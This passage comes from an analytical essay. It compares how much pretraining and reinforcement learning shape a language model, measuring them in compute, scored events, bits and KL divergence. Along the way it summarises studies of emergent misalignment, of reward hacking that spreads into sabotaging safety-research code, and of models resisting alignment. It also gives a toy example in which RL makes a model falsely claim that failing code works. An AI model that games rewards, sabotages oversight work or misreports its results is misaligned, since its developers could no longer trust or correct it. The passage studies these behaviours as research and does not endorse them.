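One estimate circulating on AI forums uses scored events as the common quantity. By this estimate, RL would have to make up 99.9% of training before it shaped a model as much as pretraining does, which would make the usual worry about RL passing 50% very premature.

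The reasoning is simple. In pretraining, the network gets a score for every token it processes. In RL, it might generate 1,000 tokens before it gets one. If processing a token costs the same compute c in both stages, then the numbers of scored events are

$$E_{\text{pre}} = \frac{C_{\text{pre}}}{c}, \qquad E_{\text{RL}} = \frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{1{,}000\,c}.$$

These are equal when RL uses 1,000 times as much compute as pretraining, or 99.9% (1,000/1,001) of their combined compute. With n tokens per score, RL's share must be n/(n + 1) for them to be equal.

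The threshold is even higher with R1-Zero's counts. To match the 14.8 trillion tokens scored in pretraining, R1-Zero would have needed 2.8 million times as many outputs as it had. At the GPU-hours it used per output, that would have taken about 106,000 times the compute of pretraining, making RL 99.999% of the total.

The arithmetic is fine, but it assumes that a score shapes the model equally in both stages. This is the strong reading of premise 3 again, applied to events instead of compute, and it is doubtful. A pretraining score concerns a single token, whereas a reward changes the probability of every token in a rollout, perhaps thousands of them. Because those changes all follow from one judgement, they carry less information than thousands of separate scores would, and the difference would have to be measured in bits. Still, one reward may shape the model more than one next-token score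 does.

A network also learns much more from some pretraining tokens than from others. By the end of training, it can complete a stock phrase like "once upon a time" almost perfectly, so its loss on the last word is close to zero and it learns almost nothing from it. A token count is a poor guide to how much a network learned, because it gives that word the same weight as a token in the decisive line of a proof.

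The number of scores in RL also depends on the scorer's design. Cursor trained Composer 2 with extra rewards for coding style and communication, and with penalties for habits such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. If a scorer judges one rollout on five criteria and adds up the results, that could count as one scoring event or five, even though the model gets the same update either way.

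The person who made the estimate thought it probably set the bar too high, and offered it as a correction to naive comparisons of compute. The correction is valid because a reasonable person can choose another quantity whose halfway mark falls at 99.9% of compute. This means that 50% of compute has no special status, though the estimate doesn't show that 99.9% has one either.

### What one unit of RL is worth in pretraining

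The choice of quantity also matters in experiments that compare RL with pretraining, because a fair comparison has to hold something equal. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of doing this in *RLP*.

Their method applies RL during the last part of pretraining. The model reads the start of a document, writes out a thought, and then predicts the next token. Its reward is the gain in predicting the real token:

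$$r = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid \text{context}, \text{thought}) - \log \bar p(x_t \mid \text{context})$$

The second term comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without thinking. The reward is positive when thinking improves the prediction. This method does not fit neatly into either pretraining or RL, because it uses an RL procedure to reward the prediction of text that people mostly wrote.

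Hatamizadeh and colleagues started from a base model with 1.7 billion weights, applied RLP to 170 million tokens of text, and compared it with ordinary pretraining continued on the same kind of data. Matching the input text would give ordinary pretraining 170 million tokens too, but RLP also uses compute to generate 16 thoughts for each document it reads. After counting the tokens in those thoughts, they concluded that the same FLOPs would be enough for about 6 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining, 35 times as much text.

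The RLP paper's other figures imply two more possible matches between RLP and ordinary pretraining, neither of which was run. In a timing test, an RLP step took 12.5 seconds, against 5.5 for a step of supervised fine-tuning, which takes about as long as a pretraining step. RLP on 170 million tokens therefore takes as long as ordinary training on about 380 million. If the two are matched by optimizer steps instead, RLP's 200 steps correspond to 1.2 billion tokens at ordinary pretraining's batch size of 6 million.

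| Held equal | Ordinary pretraining allowed | Average score | RLP's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 170 million tokens | 35.0% | 8.4 points |
| Time | about 380 million tokens | not tested | – |
| Optimizer steps | about 1.2 billion tokens | not tested | – |
| FLOPs | about 6 billion tokens | 38.0% | 5.3 points |

The base model averaged 34.2% on mathematics and science tests, and RLP averaged 43.4%. RLP's gain was 11 times that of ordinary pretraining with equal input text and 2.4 times with equal FLOPs. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the first would matter to a developer running out of good text and the second to one short of chips.

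The match on FLOPs is rough because it counts a rollout token the same as a pretraining token, although RL has to generate the token and then train on it. The 35-fold difference in FLOPs is also hard to reconcile with the 2.25-fold difference in time per step. Differences in how the two kinds of step use the chips might explain some of this, but probably not all.

These experiments don't give a fixed exchange rate that would let us convert pretraining and RL tokens into one quantity and compare them as a ratio, because the rate depends on the test. On the average score, one token with RLP was equivalent to more than 35 tokens of ordinary pretraining. In another run, both methods got 1 billion tokens from a general pretraining mix. In mathematics, ordinary pretraining raised the average from 36.0% to 45.3%, and RLP raised it to 46.4%. In science, ordinary pretraining lowered the score from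 34.5% to 32.1%, while RLP raised it to 39.7%. If ordinary tokens from that mix make the model worse, no number of them can match a gain from RLP. These results measure only abilities, in a small model. Values are harder to measure, so it would be surprising if they had a more consistent exchange rate.

### Equal counts, different models

Wasted compute breaks the link between compute and retention. A question on which every attempt earns the same reward teaches the model almost nothing. If half of R1-Zero's questions were like that, a developer who could identify them in advance could leave them out and get nearly the same model with half the GPU-hours, which would cut RL's share from 3.7% to 1.9%. Adding questions that are far too hard for the model could likewise double the share. The compute ratio therefore fails the test of equal ratios, because a run padded with such questions can have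 the same ratio as a run with twice as much useful RL.

Efficient engineering, like avoiding waste, changes the ratio of pretraining to RL in GPU-hours. DeepSeek saved chip time in pretraining by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. In RL, it sped up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small part of the network guesses several tokens ahead and the full network checks the guesses. Speculative decoding aims to leave the distribution of outputs unchanged, and neither technique is meant to change what the model learns.

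Defenders of the ratio could reasonably treat these as minor problems and correct for them by counting only useful compute. The ratio is harder to defend when two models have the same useful compute but end up with different values.

The clearest examples come from the insecure-code experiments mentioned earlier, reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025). Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave malicious or anti-human answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. If each example ran to 500 tokens, the fine-tuning set was 3 million tokens, about one five-millionth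 the size of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining corpus.

So a tiny amount of later training can have a large effect. This alone is compatible with the weak reading of the ratio argument, because influence might rise very steeply at first. The controls are harder to reconcile with it. One copy of GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 examples of secure code, and another on the same insecure code but with the user's request changed to say that it was for a computer security class. Neither became broadly malicious. All three models had the same base model and the same number of examples, and the two trained on insecure code saw identical answers from the assistant. Their ratios to pretraining are equal in steps and very nearly equal in tokens and FLOPs, yet only one model's values changed.

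Betley and colleagues also varied the data while holding the number of steps fixed. A model trained for 12 passes over 500 of the insecure examples was much less misaligned than one trained for a single pass over all 6,000.

That result came from supervised fine-tuning, but RL can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, using RL with a scorer that rewarded bad answers. It also became broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning their misaligned models on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour. Total compute, tokens and optimizer steps only increase during training, while a model's values can move one way and then back, so these totals can't measure where those values are.

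MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, used conditions closer to a real product. They gave a model knowledge of ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it with RL on tasks that the company had used in practice and that allowed those cheats. Once the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in ways nobody had rewarded. Asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12% of attempts. When they changed the training prompt to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated almost every time, but its broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. The base model, tasks and scorer were the same, and the amount of RL was about the same, but the new prompt changed what cheating implied about the character doing it.

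A defender could reply that none of this counts against retention, because the malicious characters probably came from human text, as the paperclip-maker in Claude Opus 4's answer did. That would preserve the argument as literally stated, but people usually cite the small share of RL to reassure others that a model will behave like a decent person.

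## Bits of information as the common quantity

Counts of tokens, steps and scored outputs treat every event as equal, while bits measure how surprising each event is. Learning that an event of probability p has happened conveys −log₂ p bits. A fair coin toss conveys 1 bit, a 1-in-1,024 draw conveys 10, and a nearly certain event conveys almost none. The same formula applies to a pretraining token and an RL reward, and it has a true zero. By most ways of counting, RL's share is also smaller in bits than in any of the earlier measures.

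### Ord's calculation

The philosopher Toby Ord compares pretraining and reinforcement learning in bits of information in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). For pretraining, he starts with GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, where identifying one token takes about 16 bits. Only a network that knows nothing could learn that much from a token. Once it has learned how common each token is, the next one conveys about 11 bits. Context then makes the text far more predictable, and Ord estimates that each token conveys about 3 bits for most of training.

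He checks the figure of 3 bits per token against the model's storage capacity. He estimates that GPT-4 has about 10¹² weights, which can hold about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and that OpenAI trained it on about 10¹³ tokens. That is enough storage for about 3 bits per token. The close match surprised him, because a network would need that much storage only if it learned all the information available to it. He guesses that inefficiencies in learning and storage roughly cancel out.

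In RL, the model writes a whole rollout before it receives a pass or a fail, which is worth at most 1 bit. Ord considers 10,000 tokens a reasonable rollout length, since the first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 on a competition problem. That gives 0.0001 bits per token. Tasks that take a person an hour or two need much longer rollouts, and an agent that writes a million tokens before its pass or fail gets a millionth of a bit per token. A pretraining token provides 3 bits, which is 30,000 times as much as a token in the shorter rollout and 3 million times as much as a token in the longer one. Ord summarizes the gap more cautiously as a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

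Ord warns that these numbers are upper limits, so the method with the higher limit doesn't necessarily teach more. A scorer could also give partial credit, and a reward written as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. He adds that bits differ in value, because whether an attempt succeeded always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board matters for almost nothing.

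His best guess is that RL works despite the shortage of information because its effects are narrow. RL greatly improves a model on the tasks it rewards and does little elsewhere, whereas pretraining improved thousands of skills that no developer had in mind. That may well be right about abilities, but it looks doubtful for values, given how far the effects of the insecure-code training spread beyond code.

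### What a pass or a fail conveys

A reward is worth a full bit only when passing and failing are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Each term multiplies the surprise of an outcome by its probability. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, compares this with supervised learning in *bits per sample*. In supervised learning, the model sees the right answer, to which it had given probability p, and so learns −log₂ p bits.

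| Success rate | Bits from a pass or fail | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 |

RL seems to do well in the lower half of the table, but a network takes a long time to get there. Patel points out that, by the usual scaling laws, each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same compute, whether from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 or from 1% to 10%. A network starting from random weights therefore spends most of its training at success rates where a reward provides almost no information.

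The 90% row can't be a valid comparison. Anyone who has seen the right answer can mark their own attempt, so a mark never gives more information than the answer. The entropy formula overstates the information in the mark because it includes uncertainty about what the model will write as well as whether it is correct. Suppose a model answers 7 nine times out of ten, and 7 is correct. After a few passes, there is nothing left to learn about that question. The reward still varies between attempts, but only because the model's answer does.

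One bit per rollout is too high an estimate when a model makes many attempts at the same question. A blog post, *sft v rl* (2025), argues that the information from a group of K attempts grows only with the logarithm of K. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a question with one correct answer. The marks show either which of at most 16 different answers is correct, or that none of them is. That makes at most 17 possible outcomes, and log₂ 17 is 4.1 bits, about a quarter of the 16 bits you get by counting one per attempt. The limit doesn't hold for programming, where many different outputs can pass. The same post notes that developers can also raise the capacity of a rollout by rewarding every token, so that it grows with the rollout's length.

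### Why the rewards set the limit

RL can't put more information about the environment into the weights than the rewards carry. The environment here is the scorer and the correct answers behind it.

Let c stand for everything settled before RL starts: the base model, the training code, the list of task prompts, and the random seeds that decide every random choice, including which tokens the model draws. Let E be the environment and R₁ to Rₙ the rewards. At each step, the current weights, prompts and seeds determine the rollouts. The scorer then supplies the rewards, and the rollouts and rewards determine the next weights. Following this through from start to finish, the final weights depend only on c and the rewards:

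$$\theta_{\text{final}} = F(c, R_1, \dots, R_n).$$

Computing something from the rewards can't add information about E that the rewards lacked. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. If I(A; B | c) is the amount by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A for someone who already knows c, then

$$I(E;\theta_{\text{final}} \mid c) \;\le\; I(E; R_1,\dots,R_n \mid c) \;\le\; H(R_1,\dots,R_n \mid c) \;\le\; n \text{ bits},$$

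where the last step assumes pass/fail rewards. Simple counting gives the same limit. A sequence of n passes and fails can come out in at most 2ⁿ ways, so from a given starting point RL can produce at most 2ⁿ different models.

This depends on what c includes. A list of prompts also conveys information, since it shows what its compilers thought worth asking. When a model trains as an agent, the environment returns text, such as web pages and error messages, as well as rewards. The weights can depend on that text too, so its bits count toward the total, and on a long task they could far outnumber the bits from the reward. Ord's figure of a millionth of a bit per token counts only the reward.

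The limit also helps with a puzzle that Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, raises in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). A developer can collect a model's successful rollouts and train on them like ordinary text, with a loss on every token. Judged by bits per token, this should easily beat RL, but in practice it works less well. The puzzle mostly goes away if we count only bits about the environment. Because the model wrote the rollouts itself, they carry no information about the environment for someone who knows c, except which of them passed, and RL gets that too. The extra bits in the per-token loss come from the model's random draws.

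### DeepSeek's runs in bits

These figures apply easily to the runs compared earlier, in which DeepSeek pretrained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens and then trained R1-Zero on 5.3 million scored outputs. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* makes the same conversion for RL, at one bit per output. The number of weights also limits how much information the model can store from pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights in total, which can hold 10.7 trillion bits at 16 bits each.

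| Way of counting | Pretraining bits | RL bits | Pretraining ÷ RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per token, 1 per output | 237 trillion | 5.3 million | 44 million |
| 3 bits per token, 1 per output | 44 trillion | 5.3 million | 8.3 million |
| 3 bits per token, 4.1 per question | 44 trillion | 1.4 million | 33 million |
| All the weights can hold, 1 per output | 10.7 trillion | 5.3 million | 2.0 million |

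R1-Zero's 5.3 million bits come to about 670 kilobytes, roughly the plain text of one novel. The last row also shows that Ord's storage check doesn't hold for this model. DeepSeek trained a smaller network on more text than he assumes for GPT-4, so the network has room for only 0.7 bits per token and can't have stored 3.

All these entries are upper bounds, and the ratio of two upper bounds doesn't settle how much the network learned in each stage. Ord answers that pretraining would have to be absurdly wasteful for RL to come out ahead. R1-Zero's RL could have matched pretraining only if pretraining left fewer than 5.3 million bits in the network, or one bit for every 126,000 weights. That isn't credible for a model that can discuss most subjects in several languages. Premise 2 of the ratio argument, that RL's amount is small compared with pretraining's, is safer in bits than in any other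 quantity considered so far.

### Offered, absorbed and described

Bits can refer to several different amounts. The information offered is the most that the training signal could convey, and most of the table's figures are of this kind. The information absorbed is the part that ends up in the weights. The description length of the change is the length of the shortest message that would let someone with the base model rebuild the new one.

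The information offered in training and the length of a description of what was learned can differ greatly. Suppose a developer rewards a model 100,000 times for answering in French. The rewards could offer up to 100,000 bits, but the lesson, "answer in French", fits in a few bytes. A description can also be longer than the information offered. Random draws during training affect billions of weights, and someone without the seeds would need a very long message to reproduce those weights exactly.

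Some experiments put limits on the description length. Thinking Machines, an AI company, ran RL on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, using about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. That offers at most 320,000 bits, one per attempt. The researchers also tested LoRA, a method that freezes the base model and trains a small add-on instead. Their smallest add-on had 3 million weights and performed as well as training all 8 billion. At 16 bits per weight, 48 million bits are therefore enough to describe the useful part of the change.

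*Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), from the investment firm Bridgewater, reduces this much further. The researchers started with Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, and used RL to train a "teacher" from it with no limit on size. They then trained a "student", made of the original model plus a tiny add-on, to imitate the teacher token by token, and rounded each number in the add-on to one of five levels. The add-on came to a few kilobytes, or tens of thousands of bits, although the four subjects they tested had between 439,000 and 2.5 million training prompts each.

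The aim was to prove that the model had learned something general, because a change that fits in a few kilobytes is too small to memorize half a million questions. The guaranteed accuracy on new questions of the same kind was 9% to 51% above the original model's score. So a change that makes a large difference to ability can have a very short description, given the model it started from. Finding the change took more signal than describing it. Training the tiny add-on directly with RL, without a teacher, lowered the guaranteed accuracy by about 15% on average. The student had to match only the teacher's accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how many bits it would take to describe RL's other effects on the teacher, including any change in its manner or honesty.

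Description lengths do add up, which is more than densities do. If L is the length of the shortest description, then up to a small correction

$$L(\text{base}, \text{final}) = L(\text{base}) + L(\text{final} \mid \text{base}).$$

To describe both models, you first describe the base model and then describe how reinforcement learning changed it. The two descriptions are hard to compare because the first assumes the reader has nothing, while the second assumes the reader already has the base model. For example, a detective novel might take 5 million bits to describe, and the instruction "swap the names of the detective and the murderer throughout" about 500. The instruction is 0.01% of the total, but it changes who committed the murder. It is also useless without the novel, which is why the base has to be described first.

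The base model also affects how long the second message has to be. RL needs very few bits to select a kind doctor character if the pretraining corpus contains many of them, but it might need millions to build the same behaviour piece by piece if the corpus contains none. RL's share of the bits can therefore be small even when it changes behaviour a lot, because pretraining has already made that behaviour easy to reach.

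### Which bits matter

Ten bits are enough to select one of 1,024 characters, if the base model can play all of them equally well. R1-Zero's rewards could have supplied half a million times that many bits. Two developers with the same ratio in bits could therefore train models with very different characters, such as a kind doctor and a swindler. Billions of pretraining bits may store facts that have no bearing on values, such as what a particular bakery is known for.

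The bakery example comes from a forum discussion of the imitation thesis. A critic accepted that nearly all the bits in a language model come from pretraining, but argued that goals, dispositions and general reasoning need very few bits and matter far more to safety. He compared them to a complete RL training script, which takes about 500 lines of code. At 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character, that is 160,000 bits, so R1-Zero's rewards had room for 33 such scripts. He concluded that we can learn very little from the bit count about what RL does to a model's alignment.

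A defender of the thesis replied that the bakery is an unfair example because pretraining shapes goals too. A base model might continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, which is a lot like having a goal. Once the model can use tools, such continuations become actions that still follow the human pattern. Both points seem partly right. Some pretraining bits clearly matter for values, but neither side has a way to count them, and premise 3 depends on that count.

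Another reader asked why companies devote 20% or more of their compute to RL if it conveys so little information. They ought to move compute between the two methods until the last unit is equally useful in both. One suggested answer was that perhaps only one pretraining bit in a thousand concerns anything developers want, so RL, which targets what they want, could be up to 1,000 times as efficient as it looks. For DeepSeek's runs, at 3 bits per token, a thousandth of the pretraining total is 44 billion bits, still about 8,300 times the RL total for R1-Zero. RL would match pretraining only if just one pretraining bit in 8.3 million mattered.

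A better answer was that the split of compute reflects the value of the *last* unit used on each method, and pretraining has steeply diminishing returns. On the usual estimate, ten times as much pretraining compute removes only about 11% of the loss that a network could still eliminate. RL can therefore be a good use of additional compute even if pretraining supplied nearly everything the model learned. After the exchange, the defender no longer claimed that RL contributes far less to capabilities, but that it conveys far less information per GPU-hour, which is the claim his argument supports.

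Millidge also accepts the bit count, and explains RL's success by what the bits are about. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting every word, so for any one task, most of the information it provides is noise that obscures the useful part. RL provides very little information, but all of it concerns whether the task succeeded. Patel likewise says that the two kinds of bits aren't directly comparable, because RL's are fewer but much more valuable. On Millidge's account, the small number of bits still limits RL to behaviours a few bits away from the base model. It can improve an agent that sometimes succeeds, but it can't teach a language from scratch. He thinks this is why developers increasingly train models on examples of agent-like work before RL.

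He explicitly sets aside the possibility that the reward is wrong, which is reasonable in an essay about abilities, but for values that possibility is the main worry. If a scorer has a flaw, RL's few bits specify how to exploit it just as precisely, and a model that can already write convincing nonsense may need only a few more bits to write it every time.

The usual information measure may exaggerate the gap. In another forum discussion, a commenter accepted that an RL update has less information in Shannon's sense, the sense used so far, but suspected that the gap in *usable* information was smaller, because the update still reaches every token in the rollout. Shannon's measure assumes a learner with unlimited computing power, while usable information is what a particular learner can extract. For example, an encrypted file can contain a lot of Shannon information, but almost none of it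 is usable to someone without the key.

Much of the information in a pretraining corpus is hard for a network to use. Patel's example is the sentence "Bob's favorite color is", which no network can complete reliably, however capable it is. Training still pushes the network towards whatever colour somebody happened to write. A reward always concerns a rollout that the model could produce, so it may be easier to learn from. This is plausible, but the commenter offered no measurement. A ratio of usable information would also depend on the learner. A larger network can use text that a smaller one can't, so the same corpus and rewards would give different ratios for different models.

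### Resistance as data compression

The account of "elasticity" in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a theory that predicts retention from a ratio. It relies on the equivalence between predicting text and compressing it. A compressor gives shorter codes to likelier text, so a network with a lower prediction loss can compress the same text into fewer bits.

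Now take a network of limited size that has to compress a huge pretraining set D₁ and a small alignment set D₂, the examples that teach it to behave well. Add a small third set D₃, which stands for some later fine-tuning. The network has to give up some precision, and the cheapest place to lose it is on the small set, which makes up little of the total. The theorem by Ji and colleagues puts this in terms of γ₁ and γ₂, their measures of how well the network compresses each set:

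$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

The Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining set is a million times as large as the alignment set, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about a million times as fast. They compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end under the same force F:

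$$F \propto |D_i|\,\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{D_i})$$

The last factor is the change in KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the model's probabilities and the dataset's. This divergence hardly changes for a large dataset, and most of the change occurs for a small one.

This ratio argument has a derivation in place of the usual premise 3, so it is worth taking seriously. But it predicts how quickly later training undoes alignment, not how much of the human prior survives RL. It also treats the network as trained on all three datasets together, whereas developers train in sequence, which gives the most recent data an advantage that the theorem leaves out. Ji and colleagues say their main theoretical limitation is assuming that the data follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few outputs have most of the probability.

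They tested for resistance with Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B. They fine-tuned each base model on an instruction dataset, saved three successive checkpoints, and collected each checkpoint's answers to new prompts. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than training the earlier checkpoint on the later one's answers. This held in all 27 comparisons, across three models, three datasets and three pairs of checkpoints. The differences ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096, on losses of about 0.15 to 0.32. The consistency is impressive, but the loss could also be lower because the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable answers, which would be easier for any model to learn.

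Ji and colleagues also tested for rebound by fine-tuning Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (favourable film reviews or safe answers), then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores dropped faster after a little negative training and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast drop to the model's distance from its pretrained behaviour, and the levelling off to its return there. In the spring analogy, though, a larger alignment dataset is a stiffer spring, so it should move less under the same disturbance. Part of the faster drop may be because a higher score has further to fall. Either way, the result doesn't follow from the ratio of dataset sizes alone.

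The experiment that bears most directly on the ratio used TinyLlama, a small open model with public checkpoints from partway through pretraining. Ji and colleagues ran the rebound test on checkpoints trained on 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. More pretraining gave a faster initial drop, as the theory predicts. Larger Qwen models also dropped faster than smaller ones. But the TinyLlama test covers only a 1.5-fold range of pretraining in one model, and it shows the direction of the effect without testing whether it is proportional to k.

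Later work confirms the rebound and weakens the link to dataset size. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B towards one behaviour and then towards the opposite one. The models quickly returned to their starting behaviour however long the first stage had lasted. This happened in both directions, so models that had learned to be malicious also went back after a few steps on harmless data.

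Huang and colleagues then varied the diversity of the safety data, from answers that all followed one template to answers in many styles. Models trained on less diverse data lost their safety faster during later training, even when they started from the same safety score, and even when the later training had nothing to do with safety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) also finds that individual examples differ in how strongly they push a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. If so, two fine-tuning sets of the same size can undo different amounts of alignment.

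Huang and colleagues also trained models one way, reversed the training until the scores were close to the starting level, and then repeated the original training. Models that had been through a longer first stage relearned faster, although they had looked the same as the others before the third stage. So a model can act like its base again while still differing from it in ways that affect its next round of training, and a test of behaviour would miss the difference. Ji's theory covers the pull back towards pretraining but doesn't explain the faster relearning.

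All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and the theory has no term for a reward. To apply it to R1-Zero, someone would first have to decide what counts as the size of the RL dataset. Counting the text the model wrote makes k at least 70. Counting rewards against pretraining sequences makes it 680, and counting bits makes it several million. The theorem can't show which of these ratios predicts retention, because someone has to choose one before applying it.

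## Distance moved, in output probabilities or in weights

The bits in a training signal measure the information that training offered a model. Another approach is to measure how far each stage of training moved the model, either in its output probabilities or in its weights. If pretraining moved the network a long way from its random start and RL moved it only a little further, it seems natural to conclude that pretraining made most of the finished model.

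Unlike compute, distance doesn't grow when the model learns nothing from the questions used in RL. The distance in output probabilities also falls again if later training undoes a change in behaviour.

### KL divergence

The usual measure for probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, it is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

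Each logarithm measures how much more likely an outcome is under P than under Q, and the sum averages these logarithms over outcomes drawn from P. The result, in bits, is zero only when P and Q are identical, and it has no upper limit.

A network with random weights gives each of about 100,000 tokens roughly the same probability, so it is close to the uniform distribution U. The divergence of the base model B from U then has a simple form:

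$$D(B\,\|\,U)=\log_2 100{,}000-H(B)\approx 16.6-3=13.6 \text{ bits per token.}$$

H(B) is the base model's entropy, its average uncertainty about the next token. The 3 bits come from Ord's estimate of how much information a token of text conveys in context.

For RL, researchers take the RL model's own responses and average the log-ratio of its probabilities to the base model's. This gives D(R‖B), where R is the RL model. Dividing one distance by the other would compare averages over different text, since pretraining's distance is averaged over what the base model writes and RL's over what the RL model writes. This is so even though both distances use the same formula and unit and have a true zero.

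Pretraining's distance also depends on the size of the vocabulary. With 200,000 tokens instead of 100,000, the uniform start is one bit further from the base model, so pretraining's distance rises from 13.6 to 14.6 bits. This changes the ratio, because RL's distance stays the same, even if neither stage taught the model anything more.

The divergence also depends on the order of the two models. Suppose a base model hides its mistakes 0.1% of the time and admits them otherwise, and after RL it hides them half the time. The divergence is 4.0 bits with the RL model first in the formula and 1.0 bit with the base model first. Researchers use both orders, each for good reasons. For pretraining, the reversed divergence D(U‖B) depends mostly on how low a probability the base model gives to nonsense. If it gave a typical wrong token a probability of one in a trillion, the divergence would be 23 bits,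 and at one in a quadrillion it would be 33.

### Why the distances do not add

A small example shows the problem with dividing up the total. Suppose a model has written a program that fails its tests, and a user asks whether the program works. The model can admit the failure, claim success or change the subject.

| Model | Admits failure | Claims success | Changes the subject | Distance from the start |
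|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Base model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.07 bits |
| After RL | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1.07 bits |

Pretraining moved the model 1.07 bits. RL then moved it

$$D(R\,\|\,B)=0.09\log_2\frac{0.09}{0.90}+0.90\log_2\frac{0.90}{0.09}=2.69 \text{ bits.}$$

Adding the two distances gives 3.76 bits, of which RL accounts for 72%. But the final model is 1.07 bits from the start, the same distance as the base model, so by that measure RL added nothing, even though it turned a mostly honest model into a mostly dishonest one.

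The two parts can add up to more than the whole, as a walk with a turn in it is longer than the straight line between its ends. They can also add up to less, which never happens with ordinary distances. Suppose RL had instead made the model more honest, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.009 and 0.001. RL would have moved it only 0.10 bits from the base, and the two parts would total 1.17 bits, but the final model would be 1.50 bits from the start.

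An exact identity does connect the three models:

$$D(R\,\|\,U)=D(R\,\|\,B)+\sum_x R(x)\log_2\frac{B(x)}{U(x)}.$$

The last term and pretraining's distance both average how much pretraining raised or lowered the probability of each outcome, but the last term averages over what the RL model produces, while pretraining's distance averages over what the base model produces. In the dishonest case, the identity is 1.07 = 2.69 − 1.62. The last term is negative because pretraining made false claims of success less likely than they were at the random start, and the RL model now usually makes those claims. In the honest case, the identity is 1.50 = 0.10 + 1.40. The pretraining was the same in both cases, so a term that is −1.62 in one and +1.40 in the other can't be pretraining's contribution.

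Using only the total distance from the random start doesn't help either. For a language model, that total is 16.6 bits minus the final model's entropy, so it depends only on how confident the model is. RL tends to make models more confident, and *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) found this by tracking entropy during training. If entropy fell from 3 bits per token to 2, the total would rise from 13.6 to 14.6 bits, whether the model had become confidently honest or confidently dishonest.

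### Where RL's divergence falls in a response

RL's distance from the base model is still worth measuring by itself. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) looked at where in a response this distance arises. They applied RL directly to base models, including Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B, for 300 steps on mathematics problems, then had the RL models answer 500 new problems. At each position in a response, they gave the RL model and its base the same preceding text and compared their probabilities for the next token.

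The divergence peaked within the first two tokens and was small afterwards. This held whichever direction the divergence was computed in, and also for responses written by the base model. RL had mainly made certain openings more likely. In Olmo-3-7B, the probability of starting with a full stop and a blank line followed by "Okay" rose from 0.14 to 0.65. In Qwen3-14B, the probability of starting with "Alright" and a comma rose from 0.04 to 0.58. These figures imply a divergence over the opening of at least 1.0 bit for Olmo and 1.7 bits for Qwen.

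The divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at its positions:

$$D\big(R(y)\,\|\,B(y)\big)=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim R}\Big[D\big(R(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,B(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Here y is the response and y_{<t} is the text before position t. These parts do add, because they come from successive positions in one response, not successive stages of training.

A per-token average hides this pattern. In one test by Wang and colleagues, the RL version of Olmo-3-7B wrote about 9,400 tokens per response. Averaging about one bit of divergence at the opening over that length gives 0.0001 bits per token, which makes pretraining's 13.6 bits per token look 130,000 times as large. For the same models and training, averaging over only the two opening tokens gives a ratio of about 28 to 1.

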